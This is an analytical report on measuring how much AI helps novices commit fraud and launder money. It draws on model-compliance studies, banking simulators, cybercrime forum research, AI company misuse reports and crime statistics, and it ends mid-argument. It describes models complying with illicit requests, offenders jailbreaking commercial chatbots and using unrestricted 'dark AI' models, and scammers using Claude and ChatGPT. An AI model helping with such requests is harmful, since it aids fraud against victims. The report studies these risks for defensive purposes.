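According to the Treasury Department, some money mules don't know they are taking part in a crime and believe they are helping a romantic partner or doing an ordinary job. Recruiting them is itself a scam that depends on persuasive writing. A language model could therefore help with cashing out by writing the recruitment messages, even if it couldn't answer questions about bank controls.

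### The price of a laundering service

Someone who can hire a launderer doesn't need to learn laundering, so their baseline is the launderer's fee. The Treasury Department describes two court cases. In one, five people in the US kept about 20% of the money that Nigerian extortionists took from their victims, and a middleman in Nigeria then took a further share. In the other, a Maryland man who moved the proceeds of romance, business email and investment scams usually charged 20% or more.

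Large operations charge much less. The Khanani organisation, which laundered billions of dollars for drug traffickers and others, took 3%, according to FATF's 2018 report. FATF (2026) describes the growth of "money laundering as a service", with lower commissions. *New FATF Report Flags Underground Banking, ‘Digital Hawala’ and Other Similar Services* (Rizwan, 2026), a summary by an identity-checking company, gives a range of 0.5% to 5% per transaction. These networks mostly serve organised crime, so a lone fraudster with a few thousand dollars might not find a launderer, and would probably pay closer to 20% if he did.

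The fee limits how much AI can add for a person who can buy the service. If the launderer charges a share f and pays out with probability r, the customer expects to keep (1 − f) × r of the proceeds. Even an AI system that let him launder everything himself, free and without risk, could raise his share by only

largest possible gain = 1 − (1 − f) × r

If a launderer charges 20% and has a 10% chance of disappearing with the money, the customer keeps 72% on average, so the largest possible gain is 28 percentage points. If the launderer is reliable and charges 3%, the largest possible gain falls to 3 points. Some services come close to that reliability. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* (2026) cites earlier Treasury findings that some networks pay their clients even when thieves or police take the funds.

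A beginner who can't find a launderer has much more to gain, since he might otherwise keep almost nothing. The number of such beginners is unknown, but the laundering market is large. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), the analysis firm Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered over $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks.

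AI could also help fraudsters indirectly by lowering the fees launderers charge. If automation halved a 20% fee, a fraudster would keep 90% of the proceeds instead of 80%, an eighth more income, without using AI himself. Moonstone's *Underground banking becomes ‘money laundering as a service’* reports that some countries told FATF about launderers who use AI-based tools. This is evidence that professionals use such tools, but it doesn't show how much the tools save them or whether a novice could use them.

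### What compliance rates leave out

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, tested how often models help with crime in general. They used Chinese and American court judgments to write 5,747 requests covering 269 types of offence. Each request described a situation in the first person and asked for something, such as help with the crime or an excuse for it afterwards. Ten widely used models answered, and another model graded the answers.

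An answer counted as safe if it gave no help with the illicit request. GPT-4o's answers were safe about 57% of the time. Magistral, a reasoning model from Mistral, gave safe answers only 15% of the time in the Chinese cases and 25% in the American ones. Llama 3.1 8B did best, at 83% and 85%, mostly by giving short refusals.

The overall rates combine offences as different as murder, smuggling and illegal gambling, so they aren't estimates for laundering. Models tended to give more help with non-violent crimes than with violent ones. For GPT-4o, the gap was about 13 percentage points in the Chinese cases and 8 in the American ones. Because laundering is non-violent, this is weak evidence that models are no more cautious about it than about the average crime.

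Wang and colleagues counted any help or advice, including advice that a web search would improve on, so GPT-4o's 43% can't be compared directly with the 5.6% of answers that were ready to use in the AI Security Institute's fraud test. In that test, an uncensored version of the same small Llama model gave the most usable answers of all. The prompts and graders differed, but the contrast with the original model's result in Wang and colleagues' study suggests that its refusals were hiding a good deal of ability.

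A compliance rate, like the grades in the institute's test, doesn't measure whether the person asking could carry out the advice. It also doesn't measure whether the advice is correct, which matters a lot for laundering because bad advice can look plausible until the bank freezes the money. Wang and colleagues had no human participants, and the three technical projects described next don't compare novices with and without AI either, so none of this work measures uplift in laundering.

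### Simulated banks

Banks usually monitor transactions with fixed rules that raise an alert when payments look suspicious. Researchers can't easily study these systems with real data because banks rarely share customers' payments. Even the banks don't know how much laundering they miss, since undetected cases appear in their records as legitimate payments. In a simulation, researchers know which payments are criminal because they added those payments themselves.

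In *AMLGENTEX*, Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025) built such a simulator with staff from two Swedish banks. It creates a network of accounts, pays them salaries based on Swedish statistics, and makes spending more likely when an account's balance is above its recent average. It then adds laundering that covers all three stages, including cash that never appears in the bank's records. The simulator can also divide the accounts among several banks, each of which sees only its own customers' payments.

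Older simulators insert laundering in a few standard patterns, which detection software can learn to recognise without getting better at finding other kinds of laundering. *TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives more varied patterns from real laundering. Its data contain about three million transactions among 50,000 people and businesses. Each has a profile, so software can look for payments that seem unusual for that person or business, such as large transfers by someone with a small income. Detection methods did substantially worse on these data than on widely used older datasets.

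Both simulators generate laundering automatically to test detectors. An uplift trial would put a person in the launderer's place. Each novice would receive the same simulated proceeds and accounts, decide what payments to make, and see how the bank responded. Nobody would lose money or have to be deceived, and the simulator would calculate the result without human graders.

### Scoring a novice

The main outcome could be the share of the proceeds that the novice ends up with:

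net share kept = (usable money at the end − money spent) ÷ starting proceeds

Usable money excludes anything the bank has frozen. Researchers would also record the time to detection and the hours of work. The table gives invented results for $10,000 of simulated proceeds. Its last column assumes the same 20% fee and 10% risk of a dishonest launderer as above.

| Average result | Novice with web search | Novice with web search and AI | Bought service |
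|---|---|---|---|
| Usable money at the end | $1,500 | $3,500 | $7,200 |
| Money spent | $200 | $300 | None beyond the fee |
| Net share kept | 13% | 32% | 72% |
| Typical time to detection | 4 days | 6 days | Not simulated |
| Hours of work | 20 | 12 | 2 |

AI gives an uplift of 19 percentage points over web search, but does 40 points worse than hiring a launderer. It also cuts the work from 20 hours to 12, so the novice's net takings per hour roughly quadruple, from $65 to $267.

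Some people will still be undetected when the simulation ends, and leaving them out of the average time to detection would exclude those who avoided detection longest. If the bank detects eight of ten people on day 5 and the other two not at all in 60 days, the average among those detected is 5 days. Counting the other two as 60 days gives an average of 16, and the true average could be higher. Detection time is also a poor main outcome. A novice who never moves the money may never trigger an alert but gains nothing, while one caught after spending half of it has gained a lot.

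### Keeping the monitoring fixed

The comparison is fair only if both groups face the same monitoring rules, settings and simulated customers. They should also get the same number of attempts, since people who can try again will learn that particular system's weaknesses.

The researchers have to choose how readily the system raises alerts. At a bank with 100,000 accounts, 100 of them used for money laundering, a monitor that catches 80% of the laundering accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce 80 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones. If the bank's staff can investigate only 500 alerts a month, they won't get to most of these. A trial that froze every flagged account immediately would make the bank look far more effective than it is, and might leave both groups with almost nothing. It would be better to limit alerts to the number a real team could handle and add a realistic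 delay before any freeze.

AI may increasingly do the investigating as well. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 24 real cryptocurrency cases from 2018 to 2025, with about five million transfer records from the public Ethereum blockchain. An agent started with a few known transfers, searched the records for connected ones, and submitted a list of those it considered part of the case.

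Across the 24 cases, an average of 81% of the transfers the agent listed using GPT-6 Astra belonged to the case (its precision), and the list included an average of 60% of the case's transfers (its recall). But recall was below 2% in each of the three largest cases, which contain 98% of the benchmark's laundering transfers, so recall falls to about 1.7% when the cases are pooled. The agent had at most 50 rounds of searching, so a longer investigation might find much more.

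The choice of model also made a large difference. In the case of the Bybit cryptocurrency exchange, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each came across about 2% of the relevant transfers. Astra listed about half of those it came across, while Sol listed fewer than 5%. If a trial used an AI investigator and changed the investigator's model halfway through, novices might keep more or less money without doing anything differently.

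These results don't apply directly to banks. Anyone can inspect every transfer on a public blockchain, but a bank sees only its own part of the trail. Fu and colleagues also used records that stayed fixed during the investigation, while real launderers may keep moving the money. A trial could first measure uplift with the investigator held constant, then repeat the test with a better investigator to see how much of the uplift remains.

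### Realism, secrecy and dangerous results

The share that novices keep in a simulation depends partly on settings the researchers choose. In Östman and colleagues' simulator, for example, the user decides how much criminal payments differ in size from ordinary ones, which affects how easy they are to detect. The gap between the AI group and the control group should be more reliable than either group's score, but it also depends on difficulty. If the monitor catches nearly everyone or nearly no one, AI will appear to make no difference. Running the trial at several difficulty levels and on two simulators would show how much the result depends on these choices.

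A simulation that supplies accounts also leaves out the task of getting them, which a beginner may find hardest. Opening accounts with false documents and finding mules would each need a separate test. Researchers could still give some novices one account and others ten. If AI helped only those with ten, the help would be of little use to a lone beginner. The simulation would also need to include victims' complaints, because a bank can act on a complaint even if its software flagged nothing.

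Banks keep their detection rules secret, so outside researchers can't copy them. A bank could instead replay the novices' payments in a closed copy of its own system and report only the average share each group kept. If AI helped about as much there as in the simulation, the simulated result would be more credible.

The record of a plan that beat the monitor would be a security risk because it is a set of instructions for laundering money. Some summaries are risky too, since separate results for each monitoring rule would reveal which rule is weakest. Before the trial begins, the researchers should agree who may see the plans and the conversations with the AI. They should store both on restricted computers. They could publish the group averages and give banks the details needed to fix a weakness. Other researchers couldn't check the findings from averages alone, so at least one independent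 team would need access to the full records under the same restrictions.

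## Evidence from offenders' forums and company misuse reports

Researchers can learn how offenders already use AI by reading the forums where offenders talk to each other, and AI companies can learn this by reading the conversations on their own services. Unlike experiments with novices, which can measure what AI would let a beginner do, these sources record real crime, but they have no control group.

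### Three years of forum threads

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They used words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and found 97,895 threads that began between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Many of them have little to do with AI, because the search words included "model" and one matching post was enough to include a whole thread.

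The researchers sorted the threads with a topic model, software that groups texts with similar content. Only 11 of its 122 topics concerned AI, and none of those had more than 100 threads in any month. The true numbers are probably higher, because in a check of six forum sections devoted to AI, the model had assigned no topic to 43.7% of the threads.

Most of the findings come from reading forum discussions. Two people read 3,203 threads: 300 drawn at random, 300 spread across the topics, and 2,603 that a small language model had identified as being about AI-assisted coding or hacking. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours looking through copies of the forums. The threads picked by the model make up about four-fifths of the total, and Hughes and colleagues warn that these threads alone give a misleading picture. Other uses of AI were far more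 common in the random samples.

The language model also labelled 106 threads as ones in which someone said that AI had helped them overcome a barrier. This count would have been the study's most direct measure of help for novices, but the two readers found that almost all of the labels were wrong. The study's conclusions about novices therefore depend on the readers' judgement, and the paper doesn't report how many threads supported each conclusion.

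### A gang in a box or a lower barrier

The paper's title names two scenarios, the largest and smallest changes the researchers thought AI might bring to cybercrime. In the Stand-Alone Complex, named after a Japanese animated series, a lone offender uses AI agents to do the work of a whole gang. Criminals already rent each other services such as access to hacked computers, and the agents would combine these into one mostly automated product. Vibercrime is named after "vibe coding", which means asking AI for a program in plain language without much thought about how the code works. In this scenario, the criminal economy keeps its current structure, but more beginners get in and sell fragile software they don't understand, while skilled offenders work somewhat faster.

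Hughes and colleagues found faint signs of both scenarios and no major disruption up to the end of 2025. Offenders used AI mainly in schemes that already relied on high volume and earned little per item. They filled websites with machine-written articles to earn advertising money, ran social media bots, produced e-books, and sold sexual chats under false identities. Several of these schemes are closer to spam than to fraud. Some brought in a few hundred dollars a week. The schemes still took a lot of manual work, because people had to edit the text and hide the automation from platforms.

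Coding assistants mostly helped people who could already program. These users asked chatbots to explain errors and write routine code, often for a lawful job or a hobby. Forum members warned that a beginner wouldn't know which part of a program had failed or what to ask for next. Beginners could more easily use the ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums, often for free, so a chatbot may add almost nothing to what they can already do.

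"Dark AI" products, advertised as unrestricted chatbots, attracted plenty of curiosity and requests for free access, but hardly anyone described using them successfully. People who said they had developed one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". From late 2024, users also complained that jailbreaks for commercial models stopped working within a week. Some moved to open-weight models, which they found slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make misuse harder even when people can get round them. The evidence for this is stronger for malware than for fraud, because the AI Security Institute got its most usable fraud material from small uncensored models.

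Among the exceptions was a user who, in early 2025, described selling content under an invented face, with a cloned voice for messages and a live deepfake for occasional video calls. This person had been doing it for some time and had paid for a computer and software, so the post is better evidence of what experienced offenders can add with AI than of how easily novices can start.

### How much silence proves

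Hughes and colleagues rely heavily on the lack of a market for AI-based guides and tools on offenders' forums. Offenders have usually turned useful new methods into products for sale, so such a market should have appeared if AI were giving beginners large gains. The researchers found only account resale, jailbreaks and some trivial products.

This silence is weaker evidence against large gains if it would be likely even when AI did help. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that AI gives novices large gains. If the forums had a 30% chance of being silent when the gains are real and a 95% chance when they aren't, silence would lower that probability to 24% (0.30 ÷ 1.25). If the people who benefit rarely use these forums, so that silence is 90% likely even when the gains are real, the probability would only fall to 49%.

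The first calculation may be about right for hacking tools, because they have traditionally been sold on open forums. The second is probably closer for fraud. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, an earlier check of several forums, found similar scepticism. One large Russian-language forum had fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year, compared with over 1,000 about cryptocurrency. But Sophos added that Chinese-language groups running romance and investment scams "make frequent use of AI". All 34 scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI reported daily use of ChatGPT. A study of hacking forums could therefore find little adoption even if romance and investment scammers used AI every day. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data offer little direct insight into AI fraud against companies and consumers, which they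 think more professional groups carry out.

A market may also exist elsewhere. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot that offered several AI models to romance scammers and had over 10,000 users a month. Many offenders don't need a criminal product. When forum members asked for certain automated tools, others told them to use ordinary commercial ones.

Sellers may not mention AI even when they depend on it. The same report describes a UK-based seller who had advertised ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) on criminal forums since at least January 2025, at $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that this person couldn't have written the encryption without Claude. Buyers care whether the product works, so the seller has no need to say how it was written. A search for AI terms could easily miss the advertisement.

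Offenders who succeed with AI may stop posting. Hughes and colleagues interpret a steady fall in threads about AI-written articles as a sign that the methods had begun to work and no longer needed discussion. Success could also explain some of the silence about other criminal uses, but probably not all of it, because discussion of AI-written articles began with a burst of shared tips and most other uses never had one.

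The findings on coding are the most likely to be out of date. Hughes and colleagues saw almost no discussion of agents for running criminal operations, but in a more recent test by Sperisen and colleagues, an agent completed hacking exercises with almost no human help. The University of Edinburgh's summary of the forum study for general readers, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, therefore has too broad a title. The study supports only the narrower claim that AI had not visibly transformed the open forums by the end of 2025.

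### Operators who lacked the skills

AI companies can see what offenders ask their models to do, which forum researchers can't. In the best-documented case of fraud by people without the necessary skills, described in Anthropic's 2025 report, North Koreans used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies and earn money for their government. Such workers used to need years of specialised training. Anthropic concluded that the people it investigated couldn't write code, fix faults or communicate professionally without Claude, yet they passed interviews and kept their jobs.

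Its evidence is what they asked. The examples include how to use Outlook, what a line of code with a database address meant, and what a smiley meant. The company also classified their activity:

| Use of Claude | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Building the visible parts of websites and apps | 61% |
| Other programming and scripting | 26% |
| Preparing for interviews | 10% |
| Server-side programming | 3% |

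About 80% of the activity was consistent with someone who already had a job. The basic questions are good evidence of missing skills, because a trained programmer would rarely need to ask them. A competent programmer would also use Claude mostly for programming, so the shares of activity are not good evidence of missing skills. Anthropic labels the examples "simulated", so readers don't see the original messages. It also doesn't say how many workers asked such questions, and a few unskilled workers could make a larger, more capable group look unskilled.

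OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) reports that the company banned accounts linked to several suspected job schemes of the same kind. This makes it more credible that such fraudsters use AI widely, but it doesn't confirm that they lack skill. The uplift also depends on whether it is measured for the worker or for his government. With Claude, a worker who can't program may get a job he couldn't otherwise do. If his government could have sent a trained person instead, it gains less, though it still saves the training and can fill more posts.

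In other cases, the best-documented skill gap is language. OpenAI reported in February 2026 on a Cambodian operation that impersonated lawyers and offered to recover money people had lost in earlier scams. Its members mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, and sometimes asked for replies in American English or in the style of a lawyer. They also had it create false credentials. The translation and style requests suggest that the scammers couldn't have written convincing letters from an American lawyer by themselves, although they may have used ChatGPT just to save time. The FBI and at least one law firm had issued public warnings about the scam, which is outside evidence that it was real.

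The same report describes a fake dating service, also probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. Its Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers needed ChatGPT to understand each other. They also asked it how to update their website and connect OpenAI's model to their software. The operation already had separate departments, a way to collect payments, and targeted paid advertising, which OpenAI thought was a key reason that people responded. The case is good evidence that AI can fill particular gaps for an organised group, but not that it can replace such a group.

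The Telegram bot is weaker evidence about skill. Anthropic argues that the bot let people write persuasive messages in languages they spoke poorly, and gives an example of a user asking for a compliment to send to a potential victim. But the company doesn't report how well the users wrote without the bot, how many of the 10,000 users were scammers, or how many got any money.

Some of the other fraud cases in the 2025 report don't involve novices. Anthropic describes the operator of a shop for stolen payment cards as technically sophisticated. The report's entry on a service for false identities repeats the tactics and operator profile from the card shop entry word for word, so it gives no separate evidence of how the identity service's operator used AI or how skilled they were.

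### Skill and scale in the 2026 reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) argues that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", which seems to contradict the forum study. But most of its cases show a few people, who need not be unskilled, doing the work of many. In one espionage operation, two of the operators were computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company. Such cases fit quite well with Hughes and colleagues' finding that AI mostly multiplies the skill people already have.

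The report's main fraud case also concerns scale. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with AI characters presented as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. The studio could build and maintain commercial apps, so its owners were not novices.

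The studio's hired workers needed much less skill. It used about one real person for every three AI characters, to make video calls and follow users on social media. For text messages, another model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. A person who wrote poorly could have done this job, though Anthropic doesn't report whether any of the workers did. If they did, AI gave them little ability to commit fraud alone, but it let the studio hire people it would otherwise have had to train or turn away.

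*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes OpenAI's newest scam case, which follows the pattern of older ones. A Cambodian network ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. Its members used ChatGPT to translate, invent characters, write messages and produce images of forged passports and legal notices. Some conversations suggested that workers were in debt to the operation or had tried to escape, so part of the benefit may again have gone to people who controlled a captive workforce.

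### What the companies' cases leave out

A single well-documented case establishes that somebody used AI for a particular task. It can also show which stage of a fraud the person wanted help with, which researchers can use to choose tasks for experiments.

Published cases don't show how common AI-assisted fraud is. Anthropic says that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A beginner who asks for two scam emails and gives up would probably never appear in such a report. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) counts over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. That total includes propaganda and hacking as well as scams, and excludes networks that OpenAI missed or chose not to describe.

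Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies have a commercial reason to present small experiments by criminals as a major threat. AI companies have mixed incentives, because a misuse report shows both that they catch offenders and that offenders found their product useful. Outsiders can't inspect the conversations behind these reports to judge which incentive had more effect.

Losses are uncertain too. OpenAI's evidence that the dating operation took thousands of dollars a day comes from the scammers' own messages, and the company couldn't verify the amount. Workers may exaggerate their results to please a supervisor.

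The reports are weakest on what offenders would have done without AI. Anthropic relies on expert judgement when it states how many skilled people an operation would once have needed. An offender who translates with ChatGPT might otherwise have used an older translation program, hired a bilingual colleague or chosen victims who spoke his own language.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) comes closest to publishing a rate. The company estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to commit them, and reports that they use it to identify scams millions of times a month. If that means at least two million, and the ratio is at most three to one, people use ChatGPT for scams at least about 670,000 times a month. OpenAI doesn't explain whether one "time" is a message, a conversation or a user, or how it counted scams that it failed to detect, so the figure can't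 be compared with other estimates.

### From accounts to a rate

AI companies already have the data for a much better estimate. They would need to choose a period, define what counts as use for fraud, and review a random sample of accounts, including accounts that their detection software has not flagged. The table shows how this could work, using invented numbers for a service with ten million active accounts.

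| Accounts | Total | Reviewed at random | Fraud found | Estimated fraud accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 20,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 12,000 |
| Not flagged | 9,980,000 | 50,000 | 5 | About 1,000 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 51,000 | 605 | About 13,000 |

The rate is about 13 fraud accounts per 10,000. Reviewing only the flagged accounts would miss about 1,000 fraud accounts. That estimate is rough, because five cases in a random sample of 50,000 unflagged accounts are consistent with anything from about 300 to 2,300 missed accounts. The sample has to be large because if reviewers checked only 5,000 unflagged accounts and found no fraud, there could still be about 6,000 fraud accounts among the rest.

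Most people in such a sample would be innocent, so reading their conversations would be a serious intrusion. Automated analysis could handle most conversations and leave only doubtful cases to human reviewers. Anthropic found one malware developer with a tool called Clio, which it built to analyse conversations while protecting users' privacy. Any such tool would need testing against human reviewers, since even a low rate of false alarms across ten million accounts would produce far more false alarms than real cases.

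The company should then work out, as far as it can, which people or groups are behind the accounts, since one offender may open dozens of accounts and several workers may share one. It should also keep the method constant over time. If better software raises the share of fraud accounts detected from 50% to 80%, bans rise by 60% even if the amount of fraud stays the same.

Reviewers could learn about novices by recording whether a user's questions show training in the task and whether the conversation produced something usable. If 20% of the 13,000 accounts belonged to people without the relevant skills who got usable material, the rate would be 2.6 per 10,000. Tracking this rate across model releases could show whether low-skill use was growing. It wouldn't measure uplift, because some of those people would have managed without AI.

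A company could estimate that by banning scam networks in random order. Suppose it has identified 40 networks but can't deal with all of them in the same week. While it works through them, a messaging platform could count how many strangers each network contacts. If the daily average per network falls from 1,000 to 700 among those already banned, and from 1,000 to 950 among those still waiting, the bans reduced contacts by about 250 a day per network. Such cooperation is realistic, since OpenAI began its 2026 investigation after a lead from WhatsApp. But the messaging platform would have to leave the networks' accounts open during the comparison, and each extra day would expose more people to the scam, so the delay is defensible only if the investigators couldn't act sooner.

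The result would measure the effect of losing one company's service rather than losing AI altogether. OpenAI has found that offenders may use different models at different points in their work, and a banned group can also switch to an open-weight model. A small drop in contacts could therefore mean that AI had hardly helped, or that the group had quickly replaced the service it lost.

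## What crime statistics can and cannot show

Crime statistics cover far more offenders than forum threads or AI companies' case reports, and many record how much money victims lost. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from people and businesses, has had a category for AI since 2026. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints related to AI, about 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints received. Losses in these complaints came to $893 million, about 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total.

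### The FBI's AI label

A complaint gets the label if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The label depends on what victims noticed and chose to write down, so it can miss AI use or suggest it where there was none. For example, someone who received a fluent email written by a chatbot has no reason to mention AI, while someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme may well mention it, even if the offender wrote every message by hand. Real companies also make exaggerated promises about AI. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony by the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, describes cases against firms that overstated how much money their AI products would make for customers.

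The share of complaints that mention AI varies a lot between types of crime. The percentages below are calculated from the FBI's counts.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Complaints that mention AI | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
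| Tech support fraud | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

In business email compromise, the offender typically poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. Language models can write such emails well, yet only one complaint in 183 mentions AI. The figure for romance fraud is also surprisingly low, given that insiders from scam compounds described using ChatGPT every day. The most likely explanation is that victims rarely notice that AI was used. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how much AI was involved.

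Complaints that mention AI involve larger losses, averaging about $40,000 compared with $20,000 for the rest. Most of that gap comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud costs victims far more than other types, and it makes up 19% of the AI complaints but only 7% of the others. Among investment complaints, the average loss is $145,000 with AI and $117,000 without, and among all other complaints it is $14,500 and $13,000. The difference within each group is between 10% and 25%, and even that may have nothing to do with AI.

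SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a news article on the report, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right for losses in scams that used AI, unless a large share of the labels are false. It is not right for losses that AI caused, because many victims of these scams might have lost the same money to a scammer without AI, and the complaint labels don't show which losses were extra.

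The FBI did not record AI complaints as a category in earlier years, so there is no trend yet. Any future trend will be hard to interpret. If the share of victims who recognise AI doubles because deepfakes are in the news, the number of AI complaints could double without any change in what offenders do.

### Asking victims directly

A survey can reach victims who never complained to anyone. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 5,173 US adults about scams in 2025. Six percent had lost money to a scam, which implies about 15 million victims, and another 4% lived with someone who had. Respondents said 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake.

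Gallup's 12% is more than five times the FBI's 2.2%, but the two figures measure different things. Gallup asked everyone whether AI was involved, while the FBI's label depends on people mentioning it. Gallup also counted only scams in which the victim lost money, while the FBI's total includes extortion, harassment and phishing messages that led to no loss. The 12% is based on only about 500 scams, so its margin of error is at least three percentage points either way.

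The larger problem is that victims are guessing. Let t be the true share of scams that used AI, s the chance that a victim of such a scam reports AI, and f the chance that a victim of any other scam wrongly reports it. Then

reported share = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Suppose 5% of victims of scams that did not involve AI wrongly report that it was used. If 12% of all victims report AI, and victims recognise it three-quarters of the time, then AI was involved in 10% of scams. If they recognise it only one time in five, the same 12% means that AI was involved in about 47%. The lower recognition rate seems more realistic for text, since almost nobody in the romance scam experiment realised at the time that a partner was an AI. Researchers could narrow the range by examining the messages, recordings or pictures that victims still have, although a detector would also make errors.

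### Why the sources disagree

The main American and British sources differ in what they count as well as in how they find it.

| Source | What it counts | Number | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2025 | Complaints of internet crime by people and businesses | 1.0 million | $20.9 billion |
| FTC, 2025 | Reports of consumer fraud | 3.0 million | $15.9 billion |
| Gallup, 2025 | Adults deceived into losing money | 15.1 million | $68 billion |
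| Crime Survey for England and Wales, year to March 2025 | Incidents of fraud, with or without a loss | 4.2 million | No total in the main results |

The two American agencies' figures overlap because the FTC gathers reports from nearly 180 sources, including the FBI's complaint centre. Adding the two totals would therefore count some losses twice. Both totals rose by about a quarter in 2025, but the overlap makes this weaker evidence than two independent counts would be. The FBI's total is higher partly because it includes crimes against companies, such as $3 billion of business email compromise.

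*Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, reports that federal agencies have no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of how many there are. The FBI's complaint form has no field for marking a complaint as a scam. When the office asked for a 2023 total, the FBI had to compile one specially, and arrived at about 589,000 complaints and $10.55 billion. Without an agreed count of all scams, no one can reliably calculate the share that involves AI.

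A few large losses can change a survey's total substantially. Half of the victims in Gallup's survey lost between $125 and $2,000, but the average loss was $5,578 because a few people lost far more. About 310 respondents had been scammed personally, so each represents roughly 49,000 Americans. If all were weighted equally, one person who lost $100,000 would add nearly $5 billion to the national estimate. The $68 billion estimate is a useful guide to the scale of the problem, but a 10% change from one year to the next would mean very little.

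The British survey has a broader definition. The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, estimates that 3 million of the 4.2 million frauds involved a loss, and that victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those. Gallup would have left out the 1.2 million without a loss. The British total is 31% higher than the year before, but the main results don't separate fraud that involved AI. In more recent figures, for the year to June 2026, the ONS still lists fraud as an exception to a general ten-year fall in crime.

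### Reporting rates

The reporting rate is the share of offences that victims report to an authority. In England and Wales, only one fraud in eight reaches the police or Action Fraud, the national reporting centre, according to *Fraud Incidents in England and Wales Surge 31% to 4.2 Million*, a news summary of the ONS figures. That would be about 525,000 reports from 4.2 million incidents. If the rate rose from 12.5% to 15%, perhaps after a publicity campaign, reports would increase by a fifth even if the amount of fraud stayed the same. An annual victim survey avoids this problem, so it is a better source for trends.

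Gallup found a similar rate in the US, where victims reported 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. It is tempting to correct official losses by dividing them by 13%, which multiplies them by nearly eight. But people report large losses more often:

| Money lost | Reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement |
|---|---|
| Under $125 | 3% |
| $125 to $1,999 | 11% |
| $2,000 or more | 20% |

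About a quarter of the scams cost $2,000 or more. Since the average loss was $5,578, those scams must account for at least four-fifths of the money. If reporting doesn't vary much within each row, 18% to 20% of the money lost appears in reports to federal agencies, so total losses are about five times the reported losses. That is reasonably close to 4.3, the ratio of Gallup's $68 billion to the FTC's $15.9 billion.

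Other corrections give much larger totals. The FTC cites an older study in which only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, and estimates that losses in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, about 16 times the reported amount. The Consumer Federation of America scaled up the FBI's 2025 loss figure about sevenfold, to $148 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its $6.3 billion figure for AI-enabled fraud is the FBI's $893 million multiplied by the same factor.

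This correction allows for victims who didn't report the crime, but not for those who reported it without realising that AI was involved. It assumes that victims of AI scams report as often as other victims. The summary also describes the $6.3 billion as an addition to the total, although the FBI's AI losses are already part of its $20.9 billion.

Statistics that depend on detection can fall while the crime they track rises. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports figures from a database that the non-profit Cifas runs for British companies. Identity fraud rose 9% in the first half of 2026, to nearly 130,000 cases, but cases filed as "false identity" fell by 35%. Offenders may have lost interest in invented identities, or their forgeries may have become good enough that fewer companies caught them. Cifas warns of growing concern about manipulated documents.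 If AI helped offenders pass more identity checks, detected forgeries could fall for that reason alone.

### Do scammers who buy AI earn more?

Chainalysis has published a comparison that looks much more like a measure of uplift. The company traces cryptocurrency payments and can see some of what scammers spend as well as what they take. Burns Koven (2026) told a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* that scams with payments to Chinese AI sellers took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for those without such payments. The sellers offer face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models.

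Some coverage claimed more than these data support. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* describes AI scams as 4.5 times more profitable, but the figure compares revenue without subtracting costs. The comparison also doesn't show whether AI drove the growth in fraud.

The 4.5-fold gap could arise even if AI had no effect. Large groups may be more likely to buy AI because they have money to spend on tools and employ staff who know where to buy them. Suppose there are 1,000 scams. Those run by large groups take $5 million each and those run by small groups take $500,000 each, whether or not they use AI.

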